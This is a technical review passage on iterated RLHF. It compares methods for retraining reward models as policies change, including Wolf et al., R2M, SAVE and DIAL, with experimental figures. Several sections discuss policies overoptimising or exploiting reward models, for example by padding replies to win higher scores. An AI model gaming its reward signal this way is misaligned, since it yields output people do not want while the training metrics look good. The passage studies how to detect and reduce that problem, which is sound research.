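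Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores. In one test, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both models gave the policy's replies similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other. They attributed this to a shortage of high-scoring replies in the data, which a trained policy could supply.

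In "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022), Anthropic researchers mixed each round's new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models instead of updating the existing ones. They worried that reinforcement learning makes a policy's replies less varied, which would make the new comparisons less varied too, so they had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the assistant at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training.

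Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on a fixed dataset, but the preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues removed both advantages in a controlled experiment with two policies. The first policy's reward model was trained on 44,000 comparisons of replies by early models. The second policy's reward model was trained on the same number of comparisons, split evenly among replies by early models, replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and replies by policies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the benefit came from the kind of data rather than the amount. However, the mixture's replies were also better and more varied, which could explain the benefit whether or not they resembled the latest policy's replies.

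Fresh comparisons did not keep the reward model's accuracy constant. The final reward model, trained on all the data, predicted 74% of choices between early models' replies, 70% for the best-of-several replies and 67% for replies from the weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of telling two good replies apart. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies also still differed from the reward models' predictions.

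Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes a similar process with more than 1.4 million comparisons, collected in weekly batches. Meta says it did this because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on the latest model's replies. Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to V5. Annotators compared replies from the new version with replies from the previous one, so the same labels showed whether the new version was better.

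The third version of Llama 2's chat model got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines. Meta had been fine-tuning each version only on the best replies from the version before. It began to include the best replies from all earlier versions, which reportedly fixed the problem, though *Llama 2* gives no figures. Meta also scored the replies with a second reward model, trained on public datasets, to check for overoptimisation, and saw no divergence between the two models' scores. It suspected that regular updates had helped prevent divergence, but had no run without them for comparison.

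The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* now describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the comparisons, test prompts and reward models.

### Which comparisons to keep

Wolf and colleagues compared different ways of running the rounds, using the small gold-model simulation described earlier. In each round, the policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They trained a reward model for five passes over the data, then trained the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran each configuration for all four rounds with eight random seeds, except one that had four seeds.

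The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.0001, so even a log ratio of 200 nats reduced a reply's reward by just 0.02. With almost nothing to stop the policy from overoptimising, the failures are easy to see but probably more severe than in a careful production run.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. Wolf and colleagues then tried three ways of building the dataset for later rounds, restarting the policy from the SFT model each time. All three kept the gold score positive even at large distances:

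- Keeping every comparison worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The dataset grows to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round.
- Sampling equally from all rounds, with the total held at 1,000, came second.
- Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons came slightly behind sampling.

The third option is the most informative about fresh comparisons. Its reward model had as much data in the fourth round as in the first, yet the policy did much better, so newer comparisons help even when the dataset doesn't grow. Most of the further gain from keeping every comparison probably comes from the larger dataset, since Gao and colleagues had already found that more data reduces overoptimisation. Old comparisons evidently did not hurt these reward models the way they hurt the linear one in the example, even though the networks were tiny by current standards.

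The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed with each round, but by less after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

Average scores can hide errors among the highest-scoring replies, which affect policy training most. Wolf and colleagues therefore also rescaled the reward model's scores and the gold scores to the same mean and variance, then measured the difference between the two distributions with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In every round, the discrepancy fell while the policy approached the kind of reply in the reward model's training data, then rose again as the policy moved further away. This statistic can also miss errors, because two models that rank replies in opposite orders can produce the same distribution of scores.

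### Combining reward models and restarting the policy

After four rounds, the developer has four reward models, each trained on replies from a different policy. Wolf and colleagues tried using only the latest model, averaging all four scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging the four models' parameters into one model. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither kind of averaging gave a significant gain over using the latest model. Averaging scores also requires running all four models on every reply, while averaging parameters leaves only one to run.

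The results depended on the size of the reward model. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both performed substantially better, and by the fourth round they came close to keeping all the data, though neither overtook it. These results apply to combining models from successive rounds, which is a separate technique from training an ensemble within one round.

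Taking the lowest score is also complicated by the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose one model scores two replies 1 and 3, and another scores them 2 and 0. The lowest scores are 1 and 0, which favours the first reply. If the second model's constant is 5 higher, the lowest scores become 1 and 3, which favours the second reply. The average scores are tied in both cases. A developer who uses the lowest score therefore has to put the models on a common scale first.

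Results depended heavily on where each round's policy started. Restarting from the SFT model was the most reliable, and continuing from the previous round's policy was the worst. Policies that continued this way overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Their replies had become so uniform that further training had little variety to learn from. A compromise, starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final parameters, improved steadily on average. It did not recover the runs that had overoptimised badly, and it did not match restarting from the SFT model, although larger reward models helped it considerably.

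This seems to conflict with the moving-reference experiments of Ackermann and colleagues, who also continued the same policy from stage to stage and usually got better results on summarisation than with a fixed reference. The near-zero KL penalty may explain the difference. It let policies go far past their best point before the next round began, so each new round started from a damaged policy. Wolf and colleagues stress stopping early when the policy isn't restarted. But restarting also has a drawback, because each round discards the previous round's policy training and must reach good replies from the SFT model again.

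Two larger experiments retrained the preference model on all past data and restarted the policy from its first checkpoint each round, the combination that Wolf and colleagues found most reliable. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reports three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter policy and a pairwise preference model, using labels from an 8-billion-parameter preference model. The resulting policy beat policies trained offline. A 2026 experiment from Google DeepMind, described below, used the same design with a 9-billion-parameter policy, about 22 times as large as Wolf and colleagues', and also beat offline training by a wide margin. Both results support iterated training at this scale, but neither experiment compares ways of keeping data or restarting policies.

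### Whether repeated retraining settles down

Retraining changes the reward model, which changes the policy and therefore the next round's data. Wolf and colleagues relate this loop to performative prediction, the theory of models whose use alters the data they later learn from. They call a reward model stable if training a policy against it and then retraining the reward model on that policy's replies produces the same reward model.

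The theory guarantees that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere) and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's replies. Policy training generally violates the last condition. With $\beta = 0.0001$, changing the difference between two replies' scores by 0.001 multiplies their relative odds under the ideal policy by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Even a stable reward model could be wrong about better replies that its policy never writes.

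Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that the loop can make errors worse. A standard algorithm treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's replies will help to train the next one. They derive the term this leaves out, which measures how each reply would change the reward model and, through it, the policy's later rewards. A simplified version, for a reward model trained on ratings of single replies, gives the corrected reward

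$$r(x,y)-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $U$ is the reply's true quality, $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. A reply that the reward model overrates loses reward, and it loses more if its score is sensitive to those parameters.

Honest labels on replies that the reward model overrates will correct it if the network can represent the correction. In small experiments by Gauthier and colleagues, ordinary iterated training was most likely to collapse when the reward model was too limited to represent true quality, and a larger reward model could improve the training substantially.

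The language-model experiment ran for 500 iterations with a 1-billion-parameter policy. It trained only the last layer of the reward model and used a frozen copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to supply the labels. On 817 test questions, a judge model preferred the corrected policy to the ordinary one in 63.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. But this version calculated the correction from the labelling model's own preferences, so it had information the ordinary policy lacked. A version that estimated the correction from successive reward models won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. The p-value was 0.029 on a one-sided test and would roughly double on a two-sided test.

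These final comparisons don't show that ordinary training got worse over the 500 iterations. Wolf and colleagues saw the opposite trend when they retrained whole networks and restarted the policy each round. So the danger Gauthier and colleagues describe seems greatest when a limited reward model and a policy that isn't restarted adapt to each other over many small updates.

### Updating after every batch

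Retraining on all comparisons collected so far takes more compute each round. If each round adds the same number of comparisons, 100 rounds of retraining process about 50 times as many as a single pass would. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this by updating the reward model on each new comparison and then discarding the comparison. In the theoretical version, a matrix summarizes how strongly past comparisons constrain each direction in parameter space, so a new label mostly moves the parameters in directions that earlier labels left uncertain. The guarantees require a reward that is linear in fixed features, and for large networks the method approximates the matrix.

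The method cut training time by about 70% with little change in accuracy. With 6,400 selected comparisons and a reward model built on Llama-3-8B, it reached 70.4% accuracy in 1,489 seconds, while standard training reached 69.8% in 4,982 seconds. On Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 67.1% in 1,325 seconds, while standard training reached 67.3% in 4,701 seconds.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) goes further and updates both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 labels. The experiments started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used up to 200,000 training prompts. The labels came from a separate reward model, which was based on Google's much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It sampled each label from its Bradley-Terry probability and also judged the final policies.

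For each prompt in a batch, the policy writes 16 replies and the simulated judge compares two of them. The algorithm first takes a step on the reward model's usual Bradley-Terry loss. It then updates the policy on pairs of replies, using each pair in both orders. For a pair $(y, y')$, the policy moves in the direction

$$\Big(p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;-\;\beta\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

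where $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that people prefer $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The policy $\bar\pi$, called the anchor, has a running average of the policy's past parameters. It plays the part of the reference model but follows the policy slowly. The KL term is summed over the reply's tokens.

Without $\epsilon$, a reply with a 73% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.23 and its rival gets −0.23. Because the signal uses a probability, it can't exceed one half, however large the difference in scores. The policy also learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 replies. After each labelled batch, it trains on 64 more prompts using only the reward model's scores.

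Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and returning to an earlier checkpoint avoided its effects, but both gave worse final results. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive constant $\epsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, to each signal. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, signals of +0.23 and −0.23 become +0.28 and −0.18, so the policy raises the probability of good replies more strongly than it lowers that of bad ones. In their experiment, this prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

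They don't explain why it works, and the reason isn't obvious. If the replies were random samples from the current policy, adding a constant to every signal would have no effect on average, because the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over a policy's own replies is zero. The benefit presumably arises because training departs from this ideal case, for example by using small batches or choosing pairs by score.

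### Choosing which pairs to label

In ordinary iterated RLHF, people compare randomly sampled replies. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) identifies this passive sampling as a cause of wasted labels, and discusses methods that reward the policy for writing replies whose quality is uncertain. Asghari and colleagues instead keep the policy's objective unchanged and choose the most informative pair from the replies it has already written.

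The algorithm measures uncertainty using 100 small networks attached to the reward model's main network. Each combines a fixed random part with a trained part and produces its own score. The random parts make the scores differ unless training on the labels brings them together. Sixteen replies form 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm selects for labeling the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the networks.

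Picking pairs on which the networks disagree differs from picking pairs with an average predicted preference near 50%. If all 100 networks predict 50%, they agree that the replies are equally good, and another label adds little information. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but a label shows which half is closer to the truth. For a prompt asking for the sentiment of a comment, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral".

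The full method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. The widely quoted 1,000-fold reduction is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted curves to the results and projected that their method would perform as well with 1 million labels as offline RLHF would with 1 billion.

The measured saving includes only labels, not the computation needed to write and score 16 replies per prompt. It also depends on labels arriving immediately. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 updates, and each update has to wait for the previous batch's labels. If human annotators took an hour per batch, collection would take 13 days of continuous work. The paper deliberately leaves out details that others would need to reproduce the results.

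Actively choosing which replies to compare has not always helped. Li and colleagues tested a simpler rule, which picks the replies with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, against random selection. The rule changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.5 points, depending on the model and training method, and most of these differences were within the variation between runs. Because they measured reward-model accuracy on existing datasets instead of the quality of a policy trained online, their result doesn't contradict the larger saving. It does suggest that the saving depends on how the algorithm estimates uncertainty and uses the labels.

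### Both designs assume that preferences stay the same

Wolf and colleagues use one gold model throughout, and Asghari and colleagues use one Gemini-based judge. Preferences therefore never change in either simulation, which favours keeping every comparison.

If the earlier example's drop from 70% to 35% came just before the fourth round, a reward model trained on equal numbers of labels from all four rounds would predict 61%. One trained only on the latest round, the option that did worst in the simulation, would correctly predict 35%, apart from sampling error.

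Updating after every batch could follow such a change sooner, since each new label alters the reward model. But choosing pairs by uncertainty could interfere with this. Once the 100 networks have been trained on many labels favouring long replies, they all predict the same preference, and the algorithm rarely selects such pairs again. Their agreement reflects past labels, so it stays high when users change their minds. A developer who expects preferences to change would therefore need to keep some randomly chosen pairs in every batch, including pairs the reward model already predicts with confidence.

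## Updating the reward model without new human labels

Every new comparison in iterated RLHF requires a human judgement, but the policy already writes hundreds of unlabelled replies at each training step. Several methods train the reward model directly on those replies. The replies reflect the policy's current behaviour but don't include human preferences, so some methods take the training signal from old human labels, and others from agreement among the policy's replies or from the reward model's own scores.

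### Carrying old labels over to new replies

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, describe a method called DIAL that takes all its information about preferences from the old comparisons. DIAL tries to make the reward model's embeddings of new replies (the internal states that its last layer turns into scores) indistinguishable from those of old ones by repeating three updates:

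1. A small extra network, the critic, learns to give old replies higher outputs than new ones. A penalty limits how steeply its output can change, so the gap in average output estimates the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the old embeddings would have to move to match the new ones.
2. The language model inside the reward model changes its embeddings to shrink that gap.
3. The reward model trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss for the old comparisons, so that its embeddings still separate good replies from bad ones.

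If this works, what the reward model learned about old replies also applies to new ones. But the procedure doesn't determine which new replies end up near which old ones. Suppose the old comparisons pair 80-word with 160-word replies, and the chatbot now writes replies of 500 and 600 words. DIAL can match the two sets by placing the 500-word replies near the 80-word ones and the 600-word replies near the 160-word ones. The reward model then prefers 600 words to 500, although only 19% of people do. The opposite matching would give the right answer and could fit the unlabelled data equally well.

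Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of shortcut and suggest using more varied unlabelled data. They also prove that the error on new replies is at most the error on old ones plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two. However, the bound can fail if people's preferences reverse between similar inputs, which the proof doesn't account for. The distance in the theorem is also between the texts themselves, which training can't change, whereas DIAL reduces the distance between embeddings.

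Most of the experiments with DIAL transfer preferences between kinds of text. On legal questions from Reddit, a reward model trained on English comparisons judged about 60% of Korean comparisons correctly. DIAL raised this to 68%, close to the 69% of a model trained on Korean labels. DIAL did less well when the labels covered fragments of student essays (about 10 to 100 words) and the test used whole essays (about 200 to 600 words), a change in length similar to the chatbot's. It raised the correlation with human grades from 0.52 to 0.58, while a model trained on labelled whole essays reached 0.86.

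One experiment tested policy shift directly by training a 2-billion-parameter policy with PPO on 227 questions. The policy should answer some and refuse others, and some of the harmless questions sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes over the questions, DIAL realigned the reward model to the policy's latest replies. Across three seeds, this policy answered and refused correctly more often than one trained with a fixed reward model, both in training and on an evaluation set. This is probably an easy case, since a refusal looks much the same whichever version of the policy writes it.

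An earlier method, from Lang, Huang and Li's *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024), also relied on old labels. It starts from a finished RLHF run, retrains the reward model using the policy's replies, and then trains a new policy from the SFT model. In the unsupervised variant, the reward model still learns preferences from the old comparisons, but an extra loss term treats two replies to the same prompt as two views of the same content. This term favours internal representations that keep what the replies share and drop their differences, which Lang and colleagues expect to be superficial.

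The extra term conflicts with the purpose of a reward model, which is to distinguish between two replies to the same prompt. If the term fully achieved its goal, both replies would get the same score, so the method depends on the Bradley-Terry loss to preserve the differences that matter. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the method had a 49.1% win rate on AlpacaFarm, compared with 46.8% for PPO, as judged by simulated annotators.

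### Making labels from agreement or training order

The second variant of Reward Learning on Policy creates synthetic comparisons. The policy writes ten replies to a prompt, and a small language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group contains at least half of the replies, its highest-scoring member becomes the winner and a random reply from outside the group becomes the loser. The comparisons therefore depend mainly on which meaning the policy produces most often, and the reward model's scores only determine which reply from the largest group is the winner.

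Agreement among replies is reasonable evidence when a question has one right answer, but ten good replies to an open-ended request rarely mean the same thing. The method accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious" but rejected one for a short biography of a famous scientist. It therefore tends to skip subjective and creative requests, where a chatbot most needs a reward model.

The synthetic labels matched those of AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators 59% of the time, compared with 56% for the reward model's labels on random pairs and 52% for the policy's own labels. The preferred responses averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so training on the synthetic labels also makes the reward model favour longer responses.

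Policies trained this way reached a simulated win rate of 50.2%. Human judges preferred their replies to the reference replies 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for PPO. The 2.3-point difference is within sampling error for 805 prompts, and the PPO figure comes from the earlier AlpacaFarm paper. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarisation experiments, Reward Learning on Policy did worse than plain PPO.

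In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) have the policy answer the same prompt before and after an update. They label the later reply as better because they assume the update improved the policy. They discard a pair only if the previous reward model strongly prefers the earlier reply.

This filter can't detect overoptimisation, because the previous reward model overrates overoptimised replies. If an update lengthened the chatbot's replies from 160 words to 600, the method would label the 600-word reply as better and that model would also score it higher, but only 11% of people would prefer it.

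The assumption seems to have held well enough in their experiment. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions where a GPT-4 judge compares each reply with a reference. The policy's length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for long replies, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO without updates to the reward model.

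### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

An ordinary reward model scores a reply from its text alone. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce R2M, which also gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the vectors that the policy's last layer computes for each token. The method relies on their finding that hidden states carry information about quality. They sorted replies by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward model. The average similarity of hidden states was 0.75 among the normal replies and 0.67 among the exploiting ones, but 0.45 between the two groups.

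In the dialogue experiments, each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight replies to each of 64 prompts, and the system stores its hidden states $h$ for every token.
2. The reward model reads each conversation and reply as usual and produces the vector $H$ from which it would normally compute the score.
3. A cross-attention module uses $H$ to decide which of the policy's hidden states are relevant, and combines them into a second vector, $\hat H$.
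4. The scoring head computes the score from a mixture of $H$ and $\hat H$.
5. RLOO or GRPO updates the policy on these scores, and the system collects fresh hidden states from the updated policy.
6. For each prompt, the highest-scored and lowest-scored replies become a comparison, with the highest-scored reply as the winner. Only the cross-attention module and the scoring head train on it. The language model inside the reward model stays frozen.

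With $q=HW_q$, $k=hW_k$, $v=hW_v$ and an internal width $d$ of 2,048, the second vector is

$$\hat H=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)vW_o$$

where the $W$ matrices are learned. At step $t$ of $T$, the mixture is

$$(1-\omega_t)\,\hat H+\omega_t H,\qquad \omega_t=\max\!\Big(\tfrac12\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T}+\tfrac12,\;\Omega\Big)$$

The untrained module has no influence at first, and its weight grows as it learns. The Llama policy uses $\Omega=0.6$, and the weight of $\hat H$ reaches its maximum of 40% after 44% of the run. The smaller Qwen policy uses $\Omega=0.7$, which lowers the maximum to 30%.

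The training loss is 70% a Bradley-Terry loss on the new comparison and 30% an entropy loss on the scores of all the replies to the prompt. To compute the entropy loss, R2M subtracts the mean score, divides by the standard deviation, and turns the results into shares $p_j$ with a softmax. The entropy loss is $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, which is low when one reply's share is much larger than the others. For example, four replies with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 get shares of 5%, 8%, 14% and 72%, which give an entropy of 0.87. Four equal shares would give 1.39.

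Huang and colleagues added this term because the policy's replies become more alike late in training, and the reward model then gives them nearly identical scores. But dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes their overall scale, so scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06 have the same entropy as 1, 2, 3 and 6. The term makes the top reply stand out from the rest but doesn't directly widen the spread of scores. MetaRM, described in the next section, is designed to do that.

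The dialogue experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model, and the summarisation experiment used 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models. The table shows the percentage of replies that a judge model preferred to the reference. The chat percentages are not adjusted for length.

| Version | Chat, Qwen 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO with a fixed reward model | 26.0 | 30.2 | 75.3 |
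| More offline training on labelled pairs | 27.4 | 32.2 | 67.3 |
| Scoring head trained on its own labels, no hidden states | 27.0 | 31.8 | 66.9 |
| Hidden states added, new parts untrained | 20.5 | 27.4 | 50.6 |
| Full R2M | 31.2 | 38.2 | 81.6 |

R2M improved on RLOO by 5.2 to 8.0 points on chat and by 6.3 points on summarisation. With length control, the gain on chat was 2.9 to 6.1 points. R2M added little computation because most of the reward model stays frozen.

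R2M also made the reward model more accurate on 1,024 test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled comparisons. Accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy, a surprisingly large gain without new labels. But the test pairs come from a fixed dataset, so this accuracy does not measure how well R2M ranks the current policy's own replies.

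The theoretical argument for R2M doesn't explain its gain. Huang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the reward model's error, with one term for how far the policy has moved and another for how poorly the reward model represents replies. R2M reduces only the second term, and this result assumes that its combined representation already points towards the ideal one.

### The circularity objection

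In R2M, the winner of a new comparison is whichever reply the reward model already scores highest. If that score is wrong, training on the comparison can reinforce the error.

The chatbot's linear reward model adds 1 point per hundred words. The policy writes four replies to the same conversation, with lengths of 300, 400, 500 and 600 words, and the longer ones only add padding. The reward model scores them 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their true rewards, from the curve used earlier, are 2.66, 2.36, 1.48 and 0, so the reward model ranks them in reverse order.

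R2M's rule makes the 600-word reply the winner and the 300-word reply the loser. The reward model already gives the longer reply a 95% chance of winning, so the new label increases the reward for length only slightly, in proportion to the remaining 5%. Only 7% of people prefer the 600-word reply, so human labels would on average reduce the reward for length by about 19 times as much. Without human labels, each update keeps raising it. The loss on the self-labelled comparisons falls as this happens, so the reward model appears to be improving.

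Labels that a reward model generates itself contain no new information about what people want. The Bradley-Terry update for a pair is proportional to the difference between the label and the predicted probability, so if the developer samples labels from the model's own probabilities, the updates average zero. Always labelling the top-scored reply as the winner only makes the model more confident in its existing ranking.

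Experiments on tasks with checkable answers show that this kind of loop can be harmful. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied policies that reward themselves for giving the majority answer. If 60% of a policy's replies give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one, majority voting rewards the wrong answer and penalises the right one, so 90% of the rewards are wrong. In controlled arithmetic experiments, tying the reward more closely to the policy's own answers strengthened correct updates when the majority was right and harmful ones when it was wrong. Overrating wrong answers did more damage than underrating right ones.

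Other work on reasoning tasks suggests two ways to limit the damage. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that training became much more stable when the labels came from a fixed earlier checkpoint, which keeps errors from compounding but doesn't correct them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-made labels as the main cause of collapse. Replacing the most harmful ones with a limited number of true labels avoided collapse, but choosing which labels to replace in other ways did not. In dialogue, the true labels would have to be human judgements.

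### Whether R2M escapes the circle

One answer to the objection is that hidden states give the reward model new information. The ablations support this. Training the scoring head on its own labels without hidden states gained only 1.0 to 1.6 points on chat and lost 8.4 points on summarisation, whereas full R2M gained on both. With the Llama policy, replacing the hidden states with random noise of the same mean and variance reduced the win rate from 38.2% to 26.4%, below plain RLOO.

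More training on labelled pairs caused almost as large a drop on summarisation, though, so the drop is not clear evidence of circularity. On their conference poster, Huang and colleagues describe both alternatives as giving "only limited improvements", which is true for chat but not for summarisation.

The ablations also don't show that the hidden states have to come from the current policy. Testing this would require a comparison with hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy. If those worked equally well, R2M's advantage would come from having a second network's representation of the text rather than from tracking changes in the policy. Hidden states can also reveal that padded replies differ from concise ones, but the self-made label still determines which kind gets the higher score.

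Training on many pairs can also average out errors in the reward model's labels. Suppose the reward model orders 80% of the pairs correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to anything the new parts can detect. A small module can't memorise each mistake, so it learns the pattern behind the correct labels and can become more accurate than the labels it trained on. This may explain R2M's higher accuracy on UltraFeedback.

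The reward model in *ConsistRM* (2026) stores its own labels for each item and averages them over training iterations. Tan and colleagues combine the answers of several policies, which worked 6.2% better than the best single-policy method and came within 3.6% of training on true answers. But averaging removes only the errors that vary. In the length example, every label contains the same error, so training on more pairs would reinforce it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about self-training on reasoning tasks, where safeguards reduce the bias but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

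Huang and colleagues also argue that labels are more reliable for the highest-scored and lowest-scored replies, because a large gap in scores is less likely to arise by chance. This holds for random errors, but the extreme pair can be the worst choice when the error is systematic. In the example, 43% of people prefer the 400-word reply to the 300-word one, so labelling the longer one as better is only slightly wrong, whereas only 7% agree with the label for the extreme pair.

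R2M keeps most of its gain even without training on the extreme pairs. With the Llama policy, it still reached 35.7% when trained on the entropy loss without the Bradley-Terry loss, keeping 5.5 of the 8.0 points it had gained over RLOO. Without the entropy loss, it reached 36.2%. The entropy loss doesn't use labels, so part of the benefit may come from more decisive scores, which let the policy learn faster, rather than from a better ranking.

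On AlpacaEval 2, R2M's self-labelling did not inflate the length of replies. They were about 8% shorter on average than those from plain RLOO, with both policies.

### Comparing replies with an expected score

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, tested extreme pairs on their own, without R2M's hidden states or entropy loss. Over six benchmarks, the reward model's average accuracy stayed at 76.0% with one policy and rose to 76.1% with another. They attribute the lack of a larger gain to pairs whose replies are equally good. For example, when asked for the topic of a passage about early colour films, a policy wrote "Color cinematography" in one reply and "Color motion-picture photography" in another. The reward model scored these 7.469 and 7.719, although both are correct. Under the extreme-pair rule, the second reply is treated as better and the reward model is trained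 to widen the gap, which it can do only by learning from differences in wording.

Their own method, SAVE, compares each reply with an expected score instead. A small value head, added to the reward model, predicts the average score of the policy's replies from the prompt alone. The policy generates 16 replies to each prompt, and SAVE counts those scoring above the predicted value $V(x)$ as good and those scoring below it as bad. It skips prompts that don't have both good and bad replies. At the start of training, it ignores replies that score within about 1.1 points of $V(x)$. This margin shrinks to zero by the middle of the run.

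Writing $G$ for the good replies and $B$ for the bad ones, the loss for a prompt is

$$-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{y\in G}\log\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{V(x)}+\sum_{y'\in G}e^{r(x,y')}}\;-\;\log\frac{e^{V(x)}}{e^{V(x)}+\sum_{y\in B}e^{r(x,y)}}$$

The first term raises the scores of good replies above the expected score, and the second pushes those of bad replies below it. Unlike R2M, SAVE updates the whole reward model, though with a very low learning rate. It then refits the value head to the new average scores and trains the policy on the new rewards.

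In the film example, the value head predicted 5.375, so both replies, which scored 7.469 and 7.719, counted as good. The first term is lowest when all good replies have equal scores, so training pulls these two scores slightly closer together.

This protection depends on the value head being inexact. If $V(x)$ were exactly the average score for the 16 replies, any difference in scores would put some replies below it, even if all were equally good. This may be why replacing the value head with the exact average reduced benchmark accuracy to about 69%. A value head trained on many prompts can predict whether a question is easy or hard without following every small difference between replies.

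SAVE's training signal still comes from the reward model's own scores. In the length example, an accurate value head would predict 4.5. At the start of training, SAVE would keep only the 300-word and 600-word replies and count the 600-word reply as the good one. SAVE avoids some false distinctions between equal replies, but it doesn't correct a reward model that consistently scores the wrong kind of reply higher.

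Wang and colleagues started from a 3-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives its accuracy on each benchmark before and after training with two policies. The extreme-pair results are for the Qwen3 policy.

| Benchmark | Before | Extreme pairs | SAVE, Qwen2.5-3B | SAVE, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| RewardBench 2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
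| RM-Bench | 80.0 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| PPE Preference | 68.4 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 70.7 | 70.5 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| JudgeBench | 69.2 | 67.7 | 70.0 | 71.4 |
| Average | 76.0 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent. With both policies, the largest gain is on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and notice subtle differences in quality. The score on PPE Preference, which uses human votes from a public chatbot comparison site, barely changed with one policy and fell with the other. The gain on JudgeBench depends on the algorithm that trains the policy. The Qwen3 result is 71.4 with GRPO, 69.4 with RLOO and 68.3 with GSPO.

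Only part of the improvement seems to come from following a changing policy. With the Qwen3 policy frozen, SAVE still reached an average of 76.5, and more offline training on existing comparisons reached 76.4. As with R2M, the benchmarks use fixed replies, so they don't measure accuracy on the policy's current replies.

Wang and colleagues also compared SAVE with R2M by training policies with each. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without length control, and on Arena-Hard, a set of harder instructions.

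| Policy and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 16.31 | 24.41 | 2.2 |
| with R2M | 17.45 | 21.05 | 1.9 |
| with SAVE | 17.85 | 21.59 | 2.2 |
| new policy, SAVE's final reward model | 20.20 | 27.72 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 51.68 | 59.81 | 30.2 |
| with R2M | 52.00 | 62.26 | 32.6 |
| with SAVE | 53.28 | 62.69 | 33.5 |
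| new policy, SAVE's final reward model | 54.24 | 62.40 | 33.9 |

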